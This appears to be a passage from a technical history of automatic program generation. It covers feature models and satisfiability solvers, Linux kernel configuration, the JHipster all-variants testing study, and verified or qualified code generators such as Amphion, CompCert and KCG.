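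Brooks was more hopeful about expert systems, provided they advised programmers instead of replacing them. A system could, for example, suggest tests or point out common kinds of bug. He liked the separation between the inference engine and the rules, which let developers add knowledge in a uniform way. He thought the greatest benefit would be to give inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best ones. The commercial generators offered little help of this kind. COGEN, for instance, left the design of a system entirely to its user.

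Brooks's requirement was that somebody find experts who could explain why they did things, and then extract what they knew. McDermott's experience with R1 suggests that extracting the knowledge was the hard part, because the experts kept leaving out conditions they considered obvious.

### What the cash machine's owner forgot to ask for

Rich and Waters described how people divide the work of a software project. When a large company needs a new accounting system, a manager writes a short, vague request. An accounting expert turns it into a detailed requirement in accounting terms. A systems analyst turns that into a specification in programming terms, and a programmer writes the code. Each person needs some of the next person's knowledge, and people who know nothing about programming never talk directly to people who know nothing about accounting.

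COGEN and The Last One did most of the programmer's work and left the other three people in place. A product that took the manager's request directly would have to contain the accounting expert's knowledge, and a general-purpose one would need the same for every other field. This is why Rich and Waters thought that a generator could not serve end users, cover every field and do without human help all at once. Several products gave up more than one of these aims:

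| Product | Suitable user | What it could produce | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last One | Someone able to design a program step by step | Mainly business programs that keep records | Designing the files and the steps |
| COGEN | A programmer | Business programs in COBOL | Designing the system and, in some cases, writing a fifth of the code |
| Informix-4GL | A trained programmer | Database applications, with C for the rest | Writing the program |
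| Screen painter | An office worker | Screens for entering and finding data | Drawing the screen |
| Spreadsheet | An office worker | Tables of linked calculations | Writing and maintaining the formulas |

Rich and Waters also argued that requirements are never complete, using the example of a cash machine. A bank using COGEN would describe a file of passwords and a screen for typing one in, and the resulting program could check typed passwords against the file correctly every time. But the descriptions would still leave out the protection of that file and the other matters they listed.

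The order of the steps matters too. If the program deducts £50 from the account and then the cash dispenser jams, the customer loses £50. If it dispenses the cash first and then the line to the bank fails, the bank may lose £50. A user could complete all of a generator's forms, describing every screen and file, without considering either case. The generator would then have enough information to write a program, but that program might mishandle these failures.

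People often answer this difficulty by comparing a requirement to a legal contract, in which anything left out is the customer's fault. Rich and Waters replied that contracts work only when both sides act in good faith, because no contract can list everything a determined cheat might do.

They illustrated the exchanges they wanted between user and system with their octal function, which returns −1 if the text is not a valid number. In their imagined dialogue, the user later wants to allow a minus sign, and the system makes the change and points out that −1 could now mean either an invalid input or the number minus one. A questionnaire can include such a warning only if its builder has thought of that combination of answers. None of the products in the table supported this kind of dialogue, although The Last One did prompt the user about gaps it could detect.

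Rich and Waters expected future systems to greatly reduce the work but still need somebody to do it, more like vacuum cleaners than self-cleaning ovens.

### Spreadsheets and screen painters

Narrow tools nevertheless worked, and some were very successful. With a screen painter, for example, a user draws a form on the screen and marks where the customer's name and address should go, and the tool writes the code that displays the form and connects it to the database. The drawing needs little explanation because it looks like the result, but a drawing would be a poor way to describe a calculation, such as how to work out a pension.

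A spreadsheet gives up generality in a similar way, since everything has to fit into a grid of cells. Suppose a shopkeeper enters the sales for nine days in cells B2 to B10 and puts this formula in B11:

```
=SUM(B2:B10)
```

The total changes whenever one of the sales figures does, so the shopkeeper has a working program without thinking of it as one. The next month the shopkeeper moves the total down to B12 to make room for a tenth day's sales in B11, and the formula still adds only B2 to B10, so the total is plausible but wrong. Rich and Waters observed that maintaining a complex spreadsheet is very similar to maintaining a program, and predicted that users of automatic programming would likewise become programmers, whatever they were called.

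These successes support the critics' account of why generators fail when they are designed to cover too much. They also show that giving up generality can be worthwhile, because a tool that does one common job may attract far more users than one advertised as able to do everything.

### What took over from questionnaires

By the end of the 1980s, other methods had largely replaced questionnaires like RAND's and IBM's. Nobody seems to have surveyed the firms that stopped using the questionnaires, so the evidence for their reasons is indirect. It suggests that different products took over different parts of the work.

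Packaged software most likely replaced IBM's customizer, which served small firms that wanted payroll or billing programs without hiring programmers. In 1978 Fielding found that most employers who did not write their own payroll program bought a package. Brooks expected this to continue because computer prices had fallen. In 1960 a company that bought a $2 million computer might spend another $250,000 on a payroll program to fit its needs exactly. By 1986 an office machine cost about $50,000, so the same program would have cost five times as much as the computer, and buyers adapted their payroll procedures to a package instead. A generator could also have made custom programs cheaper, but someone had to build and maintain it for each type of business, while the seller of a package could spread the cost of one program over thousands of customers.

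Jones reported that buying packages was not common among Butler Cox's clients, which were large organisations with their own programmers. The 36 that answered his questionnaire expected to use fourth-generation languages and application generators for 45 percent of their development and maintenance by the end of 1989, and older tools, chiefly languages such as COBOL, for the rest. Use of the newer tools was still growing at that point.

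Spreadsheets and small databases took over calculations and lists that people could manage at their own desks. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 1983 that dBASE II, a database system for microcomputers, cost well under $1,000. That was about a month's rent for IBM's System/3, the machine IBM had printed its questionnaires for in the early 1970s.

The new tools still used questions. dBASE II prompted the user for a report's heading, columns and totals, and COGEN users drew a screen and then answered questions about how to check each field. A dBASE II user whose report did not fit the questions could write commands in the same product, whereas a planner using RAND's generator had to learn SIMSCRIPT and alter the finished program.

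## Software configurators and feature models, 1990 to 2026

The packages that replaced questionnaire generators still had options to set, and some settings were incompatible. RAND's builders had put the rules for combining options into the same decision tables that selected the code. In the 1990s researchers began to write such rules separately, as PROSE's developers did for telephone equipment, so that a computer could reason about the options without generating anything.

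The usual notation for software is the feature model, which Kang, Cohen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute introduced in *Feature-Oriented Domain Analysis (FODA) Feasibility Study* (1990). In their method, which resembles the work Neighbors had assigned to his travel-agency analyst, someone studies the programs in one field, lists the features that users commonly expect, and records which features the programs share and which vary.

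A feature model arranges these features in a tree. Each one is mandatory or optional, and a group may require choosing exactly one or at least one of its features. Extra rules connect features in different branches, such as "A requires B" or "A excludes B".

### Five options for the clinic

Suppose the clinic's booking program comes with five options:

- M, messages to patients
- T, messages by text
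- E, messages by email
- W, a waiting list
- O, an offline version for a computer without an internet connection

The messages feature requires text, email or both, and each of those requires messages. A waiting list also requires messages, but the offline version excludes them. The builders later add a rule that the offline version must include a waiting list, because the rural clinics that ask for the offline version are always full.

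Batory, in *Feature Models, Grammars, and Propositional Formulas* (2005), gave a mechanical way to translate any such model into a logical formula whose variables are true for selected options and false for the rest. For the clinic it is:

```
(M ↔ (T or E))  and  (W → M)  and  (O → not M)  and  (O → W)
```

The double arrow means that both sides are true or both are false, and the single arrow means "if … then". Five options have 2⁵ = 32 settings, and a setting is valid if it makes the whole formula true.

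None of the 16 settings that include the offline version is valid. If O is true, the last rule makes W true and the second rule then makes M true, but the third rule makes M false. If O is false, the last two rules hold automatically. Without text or email there are no messages and so no waiting list, which leaves one valid setting. With text, email or both, the clinic can have a waiting list or not, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 more. In total, 7 of the 32 settings are valid.

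The offline version is therefore a dead option, which appears on the menu but which nobody can have. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when three of them apply together. If the builders drop the newest rule, the offline version becomes available, without messages or a waiting list, and the number of valid settings rises to eight.

Most tools of the time could express only that one feature requires or excludes another. Batory had found that real conditions were often more complicated. For example, a feature might need either A and X together or C alone. A logical formula can include any such condition. *Feature Diagrams and Logics* (Czarnecki and Wąsowski, 2007) later gave an automatic procedure for converting a formula back into a feature model.

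### What a satisfiability solver checks

A satisfiability solver is a program that finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. To test whether an option is dead, an engineer sets it to true and runs the solver on the formula. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the option is dead. The engineer can also set an option to false, and if there is then no solution, every valid configuration must include that option.

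Batory's tool, guidsl, did some of this reasoning while the user was choosing. His example was a family of programs that process graphs (networks of points and connections). When a user selected Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the set of connections with the lowest total weight that joins every point, the tool also selected "weighted" and "undirected", because the algorithm needs connections that have a numerical weight and no direction. It greyed out five options that were no longer compatible. If the user pointed at an automatic selection, the tool displayed the chain of rules that led to it.

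Batory used the solver to help designers test their feature models. They marked combinations of features as possible or impossible, and the solver reported where the model gave a different answer. This was far quicker than working through combinations by hand, but he acknowledged that "we cannot prove a model is correct". His rules for graph programs came from algorithm textbooks, whereas the rule that a waiting list needs messages comes from somebody's opinion about clinics and would be wrong for a clinic that telephones its patients.

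The solver also has no information about the code. A clinic may choose a valid combination, such as text messages and a waiting list, and still get a program that texts the wrong patient. Finding that error requires testing the program or analysing its code.

Testing every variant, meaning every different program that users can get, soon becomes impractical as options are added. Twenty independent yes-or-no options allow over a million variants, and 33 allow about 8.6 billion. Rules about which options can be combined reduce the number, but large systems usually still have far too many variants to test.

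### The Linux kernel

Before compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, a developer chooses options from menus that determine which parts of the source code the compiler includes. Kernel developers describe the options and their dependencies in a language called Kconfig. For example, the option that adds support for machines with more than eight processors requires the options for multiple processors and for 32-bit processors, and the 32-bit option excludes the 64-bit option.

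Kuiter, Sundermann and colleagues (2024), in *How Configurable is Linux?*, counted the options in every release since Linux adopted Kconfig in 2002. The number rose from 2,907 in version 2.5.45 to 19,338 in version 6.7, released in 2024, and was still growing steadily. A kernel for one type of processor has fewer, 14,797 in the case of the x86 family used in most PCs. The group published its full analysis in 2025 as *How Configurable is the Linux Kernel?*

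Even counting the options takes some care, and earlier studies had reported both 13,379 and 22,352 for the same version of the kernel on x86. Kuiter and colleagues took the variables in the kernel's formula, removed dead options and the helper variables created by the translation into logic, and added options that no rule mentions. A second translation tool gave them nearly the same total for version 6.7, 19,445 options.

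The number of valid configurations of the Linux kernel depends heavily on which tool produces the formula. For version 2.5.45, one tool's formula had about 10⁶³² solutions and the other's about 10⁴²⁴. Both numbers are far too large for exhaustive testing, but a researcher needs the correct one to calculate what share of configurations has a certain property. Kuiter and colleagues could calculate the number for only 35.8 percent of their models, mostly those of older kernels.

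Counting all the solutions to a formula is much harder than finding one, because a solver can stop at the first solution while a counter has to account for all of them. Thüm (2020), in *A BDD for Linux?*, described one way round this. A binary decision diagram stores a formula as a network of yes-or-no decisions. A computer can easily answer many questions about the formula from the diagram, but building it can take an impractical amount of memory. Thüm called a diagram for Linux the "holy grail" of research on configurable software and knew of nobody who had built one. In 2024 Kuiter and colleagues reported that building one was still too hard, and that approximate counting had worked even worse for them than exact counting.

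According to *A Fast Counting-Free Algorithm for Computing Atomic Sets in Feature Models* (2025), a single check takes a few milliseconds on even the hardest instances, such as Linux, once the solver has loaded the formula. At five milliseconds each, checking whether every x86 option can be on and whether it can be off would take about two and a half minutes. Fewer checks are needed in practice, because each solution the solver returns shows that many options can take the values they have in it. *A Comparative Analysis of Backbone Algorithms for Configurable Software Systems* (2026) compares algorithms for this task.

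The Linux kernel's feature model is growing faster than SAT solvers are improving. In *Can SAT Solvers Keep Up With the Linux Kernel's Feature Model?*, Kuiter, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran solvers from different years on kernels from different years. Even with the best solver available at the time, analysis slowed by 10 percent a year, so performance halves about every seven years. A check that takes milliseconds can slow down for a long time before anybody notices, but the slowdown becomes noticeable sooner in analyses that need many thousands of checks.

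Linux developers also have to keep the option list and the code consistent. *Feature consistency in compile-time-configurable system software* (2011) describes doing this by hand as error-prone. If a developer renames an option in Kconfig but not in the source code, for example, the code that depends on the old name is left out of every kernel, and analyzing the option list alone will not detect the loss. Users may also find that an option they want conflicts with their earlier choices. *A Demo of ConfigFix* (2025) presents a solver-based tool to help resolve such conflicts, but notes that the official kernel had not yet adopted any configuration technique from academic research.

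### Building every JHipster application

JHipster, an open-source tool first released in 2013, asks a developer a series of questions, such as which type of database to use, and generates a complete web application from the answers. Some questions appear only after certain answers. The server code is in Java and the browser code is in JavaScript.

Where RAND's generator kept its statements and decision tables apart, JHipster's authors wrote the conditions into the code templates. A simplified version of the template for connecting to a database would be:

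```
if the database is SQL:      add the lines that switch on SQL storage
always:                      public class DatabaseConfiguration
if the database is MongoDB:  add "extends AbstractMongoConfiguration"
```

Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, set out to build and test every application that JHipster 3.6.1 could generate. They first spent two weeks writing a feature model from the source code of its questionnaire. The model had 48 features and 15 constraints between them. If each feature could be chosen freely, there would be about 281 trillion combinations, but the constraints and the limit of one answer to most questions left 162,508 valid ones.

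They then narrowed the model by excluding the Oracle database, which was hard to install automatically, and applications with only a server or only a browser part, and by including all three optional testing tools in every variant. They treated Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, as an extra choice. That left 26,256 variants.

For each variant, a script generated the application, compiled it, ran the tests that JHipster supplies, built an executable program and filled it with sample data. Of the 26,256 variants, 9,376 failed to compile or build, which is 35.7 percent. To find out why, Halin and colleagues searched the results for combinations of options that always failed, and compared what they found with the project's bug reports. Six combinations accounted for nearly all the failures:

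| Options chosen together | Failed variants | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| MariaDB database, Gradle build tool | 3,519 | A template lacked a library that the application needs |
| UAA login server, Docker | 1,703 | Nobody had made a Docker package for the login server |
| UAA login server, Ehcache data cache | 1,667 | The application could not reach the login server |
| MariaDB, Docker, single application, no search engine | 1,468 | A template lacked a condition |
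| SQL database, OAuth2 login | 649 | Not established, as JHipster's developers could not reproduce the failure |
| MongoDB database, login through social networks | 128 | A Java file lacked an import line |

These add up to 9,134 failures, or 97 percent of the total. Halin and colleagues give 99.1 percent, which does not match their own counts. They traced the other 242 failures to network trouble and their testing tools. No option caused failures alone. MariaDB worked with Maven, the other build tool, and Gradle worked with other databases, so a developer who tried each option once could have missed the fault.

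The 35.7 percent is a share of variants, not of users. Gradle, for instance, appeared in fewer than 20 percent of installations. However, the tests ran on average only 45 percent of the lines of Java and 32 percent of the JavaScript, so some of the variants that passed probably contained faults too.

Two people spent four months building the system that tested JHipster's variants. For each variant, it had to start the right database, use the right build command and load suitable sample data, and 15 of JHipster's features affected how it ran. Halin and colleagues concluded that testing a configurable system requires building another configurable system. After a failure, they often could not tell at first whether the fault was in JHipster or in their own scripts. In the last of their three full runs, they had to rerun 2,325 variants that had failed with the same network error.

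The run used 80 machines for four nights, 5.2 terabytes of disk space and 4,376 hours of processor time, or ten minutes per variant.

### Testing a sample

JHipster's developers tested 12 variants after every code change, and all 12 worked. They chose the 12 using their knowledge of the technology and data on which options people used. The free service that ran their tests could run only five jobs at once, so testing more variants would have delayed every change. Halin and colleagues decided not to report the faults, to see how quickly users would find them. JHipster 3.6.1 came out in mid-August 2016. Users reported the MongoDB fault within two weeks and the two main MariaDB faults in late September and late November.

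Because the researchers knew the result for every variant, they could calculate how many of the six faults a smaller sample would have revealed:

| Sample | Variants | Faults found, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| JHipster's own choice | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 12 | 2.7 on average |
| Chosen to differ as much as possible | 12 | 2.8 on average |
| Every pair of options | 41 | 5 |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 on average |
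| Every set of three options | 126 | 6 |
| Random | 126 | 5.3 on average |

A pairwise sample includes every valid pair of option settings at least once. It can be small because a single variant with 48 options contains 1,128 pairs. Five of the faults needed only two options, so the sample was bound to include them. Covering every set of three options does not guarantee finding a fault that needs four, and the 126 variants included the four-option fault by chance.

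Random samples usually catch common faults but often miss rare ones. If a fault affects a share p of the variants, n random picks miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The MariaDB and Gradle fault affected 13 percent of variants, so 12 picks would miss it 18 percent of the time. The MongoDB fault affected half a percent, so 126 picks would miss it 54 percent of the time.

Other evidence suggests that interactions between only a few options are common. Halin and colleagues cite a study of 43 Linux bugs in which 22 involved two options. They also compared their results with five studies of other configurable systems, which generally found that samples covering pairs or sets of three options are a good compromise. Those studies used lists of known faults or small systems, so their estimates of what the samples had missed were less precise.

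JHipster's developers argued against changing its sample because a random one could miss a problem in a very popular option and force an emergency release, while a fault in a rare option does less damage. Julien Dubois, the lead developer, knew that some combinations caused trouble but had not realised how many. He considered the wide choice of technologies JHipster's strength. The project later raised its sample to 19 variants and tested more in daily runs. The results support keeping the popular variants and adding a set chosen for its variety, since 12 varied ones would have found about three faults that the popular ones missed.

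Pairwise samples are much harder to produce for Linux. The x86 kernel's 14,797 options form about 109 million pairs, and Thüm noted that combinatorial sampling methods typically do not scale that far. Most researchers therefore build random kernels. Halin and colleagues report that Melo and colleagues compiled more than 42,000 of them in a month of computing, and that only 226 compiled without a warning. Many compiler warnings are harmless, so the rest were not necessarily broken.

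### Analysing all variants together

A different approach is to analyse the templates or source code once, with the conditions still in it. Suppose the clinic's program contains these two parts:

```
if text messages are chosen:   define the procedure send_text
if a waiting list is chosen:   when a place comes free, call send_text
```

The program will not compile if it calls `send_text` without defining it. To look for such a case, a tool adds the conditions that W is true and T is false to the feature model's formula, then runs a solver on the result. The solver finds a valid setting with email, messages and a waiting list but no texts, so the builders know this variant is broken without generating it. If they rewrite the second part to send an email when texts are unavailable, a similar query covers every variant again. The method works even for a system with 10⁶³² variants, because the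 number of queries depends on the amount of code, not the number of variants.

Researchers have type-checked the whole Linux kernel in this way, looking for errors such as missing definitions. Others have modified the software that runs programs so that it can run many variants at once. Varex, an interpreter for the web language PHP, ran the tests of the publishing system WordPress this way, executing shared code once and separating the variants only where they differed. Apel and colleagues used six configurable systems to compare this kind of joint analysis with testing each variant separately. Both methods found all the faults, but the joint analysis was much faster.

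A joint analysis tool has to handle every language whose code the options affect. JHipster's conditions appear in Java, JavaScript, build files and Docker files, and Halin and colleagues left joint analysis out of their study because adapting the tools would have taken too much work. Of the six faults they found, only the missing import line prevented an application from compiling, and it caused 128 of the 9,376 failures. A Java type checker would probably have caught that fault and missed the others, which involved libraries, packaging and connections between servers.

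The saving also depends on the variants having much in common. If two options change the data that a program works on, an interpreter may have to track as many as four versions of the data, and ten such options could require 1,024. Type checking avoids this because it does not run the program, but it finds only the kinds of error it was built to detect. A check for missing definitions would accept all seven of the clinic's variants even if every one let two patients book the same slot.

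## Code generators with checked output, 1994 to 2026

Halin and colleagues judged the applications JHipster generated by building them and running tests, because a web application rarely has a formal specification to check it against. Some technical fields have precise descriptions, such as the geometry of the solar system or the definition of a programming language. A generator for such a field can supply evidence that its programs are correct, which makes these fields the strongest case for generating software by rule.

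Engineers can get this evidence by proving once that the generator always works, by qualifying it (testing and documenting it to a standard that a regulator accepts), or by checking every program it generates.

### Amphion

Planetary scientists use SPICELIB, a FORTRAN library from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to work out where planets and spacecraft are. Many thought it easier to write their own code than to learn the library. NASA and the research institute SRI International built Amphion so that scientists could draw the problem instead. *The deductive composition of astronomical software from subroutine libraries* (Stickel, Waldinger and colleagues, 1994) described Amphion's method, which continued Waldinger's earlier work with Manna on deriving programs from proofs.

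*AMPHION*, by Lowry, Philpot and colleagues, gives the example of a scientist who wants to know the angle at which sunlight strikes Jupiter at the point directly below the Galileo spacecraft. The scientist picks Jupiter, Galileo, the Sun and the light rays from menus, connects them in a diagram, and marks the time as the input and the angle as the output. Amphion translates the diagram into logic, and a theorem prover constructs a proof that the angle can be found. The proof starts from a domain theory, a set of axioms about geometry and about what each library routine computes, so the steps of the proof correspond to library calls.

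The resulting program had 19 subroutine calls and took 52 seconds to generate. It also handles a detail that a hurried programmer might miss. Light that reaches Galileo at time E left Jupiter earlier, and it left the Sun about 43 minutes before that. The program therefore calculates two earlier times:

```
X  = E − (light's travel time from Jupiter to Galileo)
X1 = X − (light's travel time from the Sun to Jupiter)
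```

It then looks up Jupiter's position at time X and the Sun's at time X1.

Amphion had generated more than a hundred programs by then, and only four had taken more than three minutes. Lowry and colleagues estimated that it made scientists about ten times as productive, but they based this on qualitative assessments. They also wrote that each program was guaranteed to be correct "with respect to the domain theory", so people would need to verify only the theory, and only once.

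The printed example program shows why the theory needs that verification. The program finds the point on Jupiter's surface in coordinates centred on Jupiter, then converts it to coordinates centred on the solar system. The conversion should rotate the axes and add Jupiter's position, but the listing subtracts that position. Suppose the axes already line up, the Sun is at 0, and Jupiter's centre is at 780 million kilometres. The point facing the Sun is 0.07 million kilometres nearer, at 779.93. The listing puts it at −0.07 − 780 = −780.07, on the far side of the Sun, so the program reports that the Sun is directly underfoot when it is directly overhead. The mistake may have been only in the printed figure, but a faulty axiom about coordinates would have the same effect, and the proof would still be valid.

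A SPICELIB expert and specialists in formal methods took three months to write the first version of the domain theory. Lowry and colleagues hoped that scientists would eventually write such theories with little help, but the tools for this did not yet exist.

### Checking each program

One can also check a generator's output without examining how the generator works. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied this idea to programs that an operating system receives from untrusted sources. The operating system publishes a safety policy, the supplier attaches a formal proof that the program's machine code obeys the policy, and the operating system checks the proof before running the code. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code.

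They tried it on packet filters, which are small programs that choose which network messages to pass on. An invented filter, counting bytes from 0, might be:

```
if the packet has fewer than 24 bytes, reject it
read byte 23
if the byte is 6, accept the packet, otherwise reject it
```

Suppose the policy allows a filter to read only bytes inside the packet. The proof is that the filter reaches its second line only when the packet has at least 24 bytes, so byte 23 exists. Without the first line there would be no valid proof, and the operating system would refuse the filter. The operating system checked each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than ones that relied on safe languages or run-time checks. The hard part was producing the proofs. The policy covers only safety, so a filter that looked for a 7 instead of a 6 would pass the check and accept the wrong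 packets.

Translation validation compares a generated program with its source. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed it in *Translation Validation* (1998) as an alternative to proving a compiler correct. Even a minor revision to a proved compiler means redoing the proof, which discourages people from improving it. Their tool checked each piece of C code that a compiler produced from Signal, a language for control systems.

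One of their examples reads a number, counts down to 1, and then reads another. The C code, slightly simplified, works like this:

```
ZN = 1
repeat:
    if ZN <= 1, read N
    otherwise, N = ZN − 1
    write N
    ZN = N
```

With inputs 3 and 5, the generated program writes 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The Signal source states conditions instead of a sequence of steps: ZN is the previous value of N, an input arrives exactly when ZN is at most 1, and N is the input if there is one and ZN − 1 if not. The validator compares the two programs at the end of each pass through the loop. If it can show that they agree at the start, and that agreement after any pass implies agreement after the next, they agree for every sequence of inputs.

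If a bug in the compiler changes `ZN <= 1` to `ZN < 1`, the C code writes 0 on the first pass instead of reading a number as the source does. The validator reports this scenario as a counterexample, which the compiler's developers can use to find the bug. When the comparison succeeds, the validator writes out its proof, and a much simpler program checks it. An engineer then has to trust only that checker and the translation of both programs into logic.

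### AutoBayes and AutoFilter

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center combined templates with proofs of this kind. AutoBayes writes programs that analyse data, and AutoFilter writes programs that estimate a spacecraft's position or orientation from noisy sensor readings. The user supplies a mathematical model, such as one in which the pixels of an image fall into several classes, each with its own typical brightness.

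Denney, Fischer and Schumann (2004) explained in *Using Automated Theorem Provers to Certify Auto-Generated Aerospace Software* that each template combines a general algorithm with the conditions under which it applies. The system must prove that the conditions hold for the user's model before it fills in the template. For example, the basic Kalman filter is a standard way to combine a predicted position with new readings, but it assumes linear equations, so the system should reject its template for a model with a squared term.

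The template also writes annotations for the prover. An invented example sets the six elements of a list to zero:

```
for i = 0 to 5:
    (so far, v[0] to v[i−1] have values)
    v[i] = 0
(now v[0] to v[5] have values)
```

The notes in brackets have no effect on the program, but the prover needs them because no single line of the loop describes its progress. The template's author can write them because he or she knows what the loop is for, while a machine would find it hard to invent them for an unfamiliar program. A separate tool turns the annotated code into proof tasks. One task here is to show that if the earlier elements have values and v[i] receives one, then v[0] to v[i] all have values. If a note is wrong, the proof should fail, so nobody has to trust the notes.

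Denney and colleagues tested the method on four programs of 431 to 1,039 lines, not counting annotations. Two were AutoFilter programs, one for the attitude control system of the Deep Space One probe and one for a simulation of the Space Shuttle docking with the International Space Station. The other two, from AutoBayes, analysed Hubble images of planetary nebulae. The researchers tried to prove between two and four properties of each program, five different ones in all, and gave each of five theorem provers 60 seconds per task. The results for the best prover were:

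| Property | Programs | Original tasks | Not proved | Tasks after simplification | Not proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program never reads or writes outside an array | All four | 110 | 4 | 26 | 0 |
| Every variable has a value before the program uses it | All four | 164 | 38 | 582 | 0 |
| The filter uses every input | Both AutoFilter programs | 19 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Certain matrices are symmetric | Both AutoFilter programs | 18 | 9 | 1,345 | 0 |
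| Certain lists of numbers add up to 1 | One AutoBayes program | 54 | 26 | 14 | 0 |

The best prover failed on 85 of the 365 original tasks, or 23 percent. The researchers then wrote rules that split large tasks into smaller ones and removed complications typical of these programs. After that, the best prover proved all 1,987 tasks in about half an hour, while the other four each failed on about 7 to 30.

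The symmetry tasks show why simplification mattered so much. A matrix is symmetric if the entry in row i and column j equals the one in row j and column i. One prover could prove that a 2 × 2 matrix stays symmetric after two changes to its diagonal, but it failed with a 3 × 3 matrix or a third change. The navigation programs used matrices as large as 6 × 6, with up to 36 changes. The simplification rules split such a task into many easy comparisons, which raised the number of symmetry tasks from 18 to 1,345.

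The table leaves out two tasks that could not be proved because they were false. The specifications of both AutoFilter programs ignored part of the initial data, so the filters did not use every input. This is a useful result, but users cannot easily tell whether a prover ran out of time on a true statement or failed on a false one, so somebody has to investigate each failure.

Proving the five properties also does little to show that a program gives the right answer. A navigation program could stay within its array bounds, use every reading and keep its matrices symmetric while using the wrong equation. Denney and colleagues chose to prove separate safety properties instead of full correctness because this made the proof tasks easier.

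### CompCert and the Csmith tests

A compiler is also a program generator, and its input is a formal language that many people use, so it can repay the work of a full proof. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, described CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into instructions for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. He proved, in essence:

```
If CompCert translates a program S into a program C,
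and S runs with behaviour B and never does anything undefined,
then C also runs with behaviour B.
```

Behaviour here means everything an outside observer can see, including inputs, outputs and whether the program stops. Undefined actions include reading beyond the end of an array. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the statement too, so Leroy relied on ordinary testing to show that CompCert was useful. On a small set of test programs, the code CompCert produced ran 12 percent slower on average than code from GCC, a widely used compiler, at its second optimisation level.

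Leroy wrote the compiler and its proof in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The work came to about 42,000 lines and took three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14 percent of the lines, the language definitions 10 percent, and the proof 76 percent.

For one part of the compiler he used output checking instead. A processor has only a few registers, the fast storage places for numbers, and the compiler must decide which values can share one:

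```
a = read()
b = read()
c = a + b
print(c)
```

The program needs `a` and `b` at the same time, so they must be in different registers. It no longer needs `a` after the addition, so `c` can reuse that register. Finding a good arrangement for a long procedure is hard, but checking one mostly means confirming that no two conflicting values share a register. Leroy therefore let an unproved program find the arrangement and proved only the checker correct. He pointed out that this gives as strong a guarantee as proving the whole step, because compilation stops if an arrangement fails the check.

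In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs that each have exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, for example, miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so it returned true.

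They found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the part that reads C source and simplifies it, which Leroy had not proved. One affected this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1, for true. CompCert's version returned 0.

Two more bugs came from the formal definition of the PowerPC. One kind of instruction stores its memory offset in 16 bits, so the offset cannot go below −32,768. The definition omitted this limit, and CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The proof was valid for the processor as Leroy had defined it, which differed slightly from the real one. The assembler, which turns the instructions into binary code, rejected this one, so no wrong program resulted.

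Leroy had already listed the unproved parts and the language definitions among the things users still had to trust. After the reports, he extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. Csmith's programs did not use text strings, floating-point numbers or dynamic memory, so the test did not cover all of CompCert. The result is still good evidence for the proof, because the same method found bugs in the optimising stages of all the other compilers and none in CompCert's.

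### Qualifying a generator for aircraft

Aviation authorities accept a code generator without a proof like Leroy's if its makers develop and test it almost as strictly as the flight software itself. The best-known example is KCG, first released in 1999, which generates code from SCADE, a language for control software in aircraft, trains and nuclear plants.

A SCADE program describes what happens on each cycle of a repeating process. This one averages the current sensor reading with the previous one:

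```
average = x -> (x + pre x) / 2.0
```

The expression `pre x` is the previous reading, and the part before the arrow gives the result for the first cycle, when there is no previous reading. Readings of 10, 14 and 12 therefore give 10, 12 and 13. If an engineer forgets the `x ->`, the first average depends on a value that does not exist, and KCG will not generate code for a program that outputs that average. It also rejects programs with circular dependencies and programs that might read outside an array.

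*Scade 6*, by Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, explained how the team qualified the code generator KCG. The team wrote about 100 pages of formal rules for which programs are acceptable, and a detailed design of more than 1,000 pages. One group wrote the generator from the specifications, and an independent group tested it against them. The generator has about 50,000 lines of code. By then, engineers had used SCADE and KCG in about a hundred avionics systems at level A, the level for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

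The researchers had also drafted a proof for the core of the language, but thought that extending it to the whole language by hand was infeasible. The record of use is reassuring, but it does not rule out faults in rare combinations of features. The paper does not give the number of faults users reported.

The aviation standard DO-178C and its companion DO-330 define five levels of tool qualification. Taft explained in *Streamlining Software Development with Certifiable Code Generation* that the strictest, TQL-1, applies to tools that write flight code. A project that uses a TQL-1 generator doesn't have to review and test the generated source code separately, so its engineers can concentrate on the model and the finished application. With an unqualified generator, they must verify the code as thoroughly as handwritten code.

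Qualifying a tool takes so much work that projects often stay on an old version, and one company may end up using several versions at once. Pnueli and colleagues saw the same drawback in compiler proofs. Taft works for AdaCore, which sells a competing generator, QGen, with a licence meant to solve this problem. He wrote that QGen had saved thousands of hours for developers at Collins Aerospace, which makes flight computers, but he did not explain the estimate.

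NASA has often used generators without such qualification. *Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software* (Denney and Fischer, 2005) called trust in the output of commercial generators "notoriously difficult to achieve". *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software* (Denney and Fischer, 2009) reported that NASA increasingly used generated code in flight, but still had to test it fully because the generators were typically not qualified. To address this, the paper described AutoCert, a tool that checks the code whichever generator produced it. Both papers describe a lack of evidence, not known defects, and there is no count of bugs in commercial model-based generators comparable to Csmith's for compilers.

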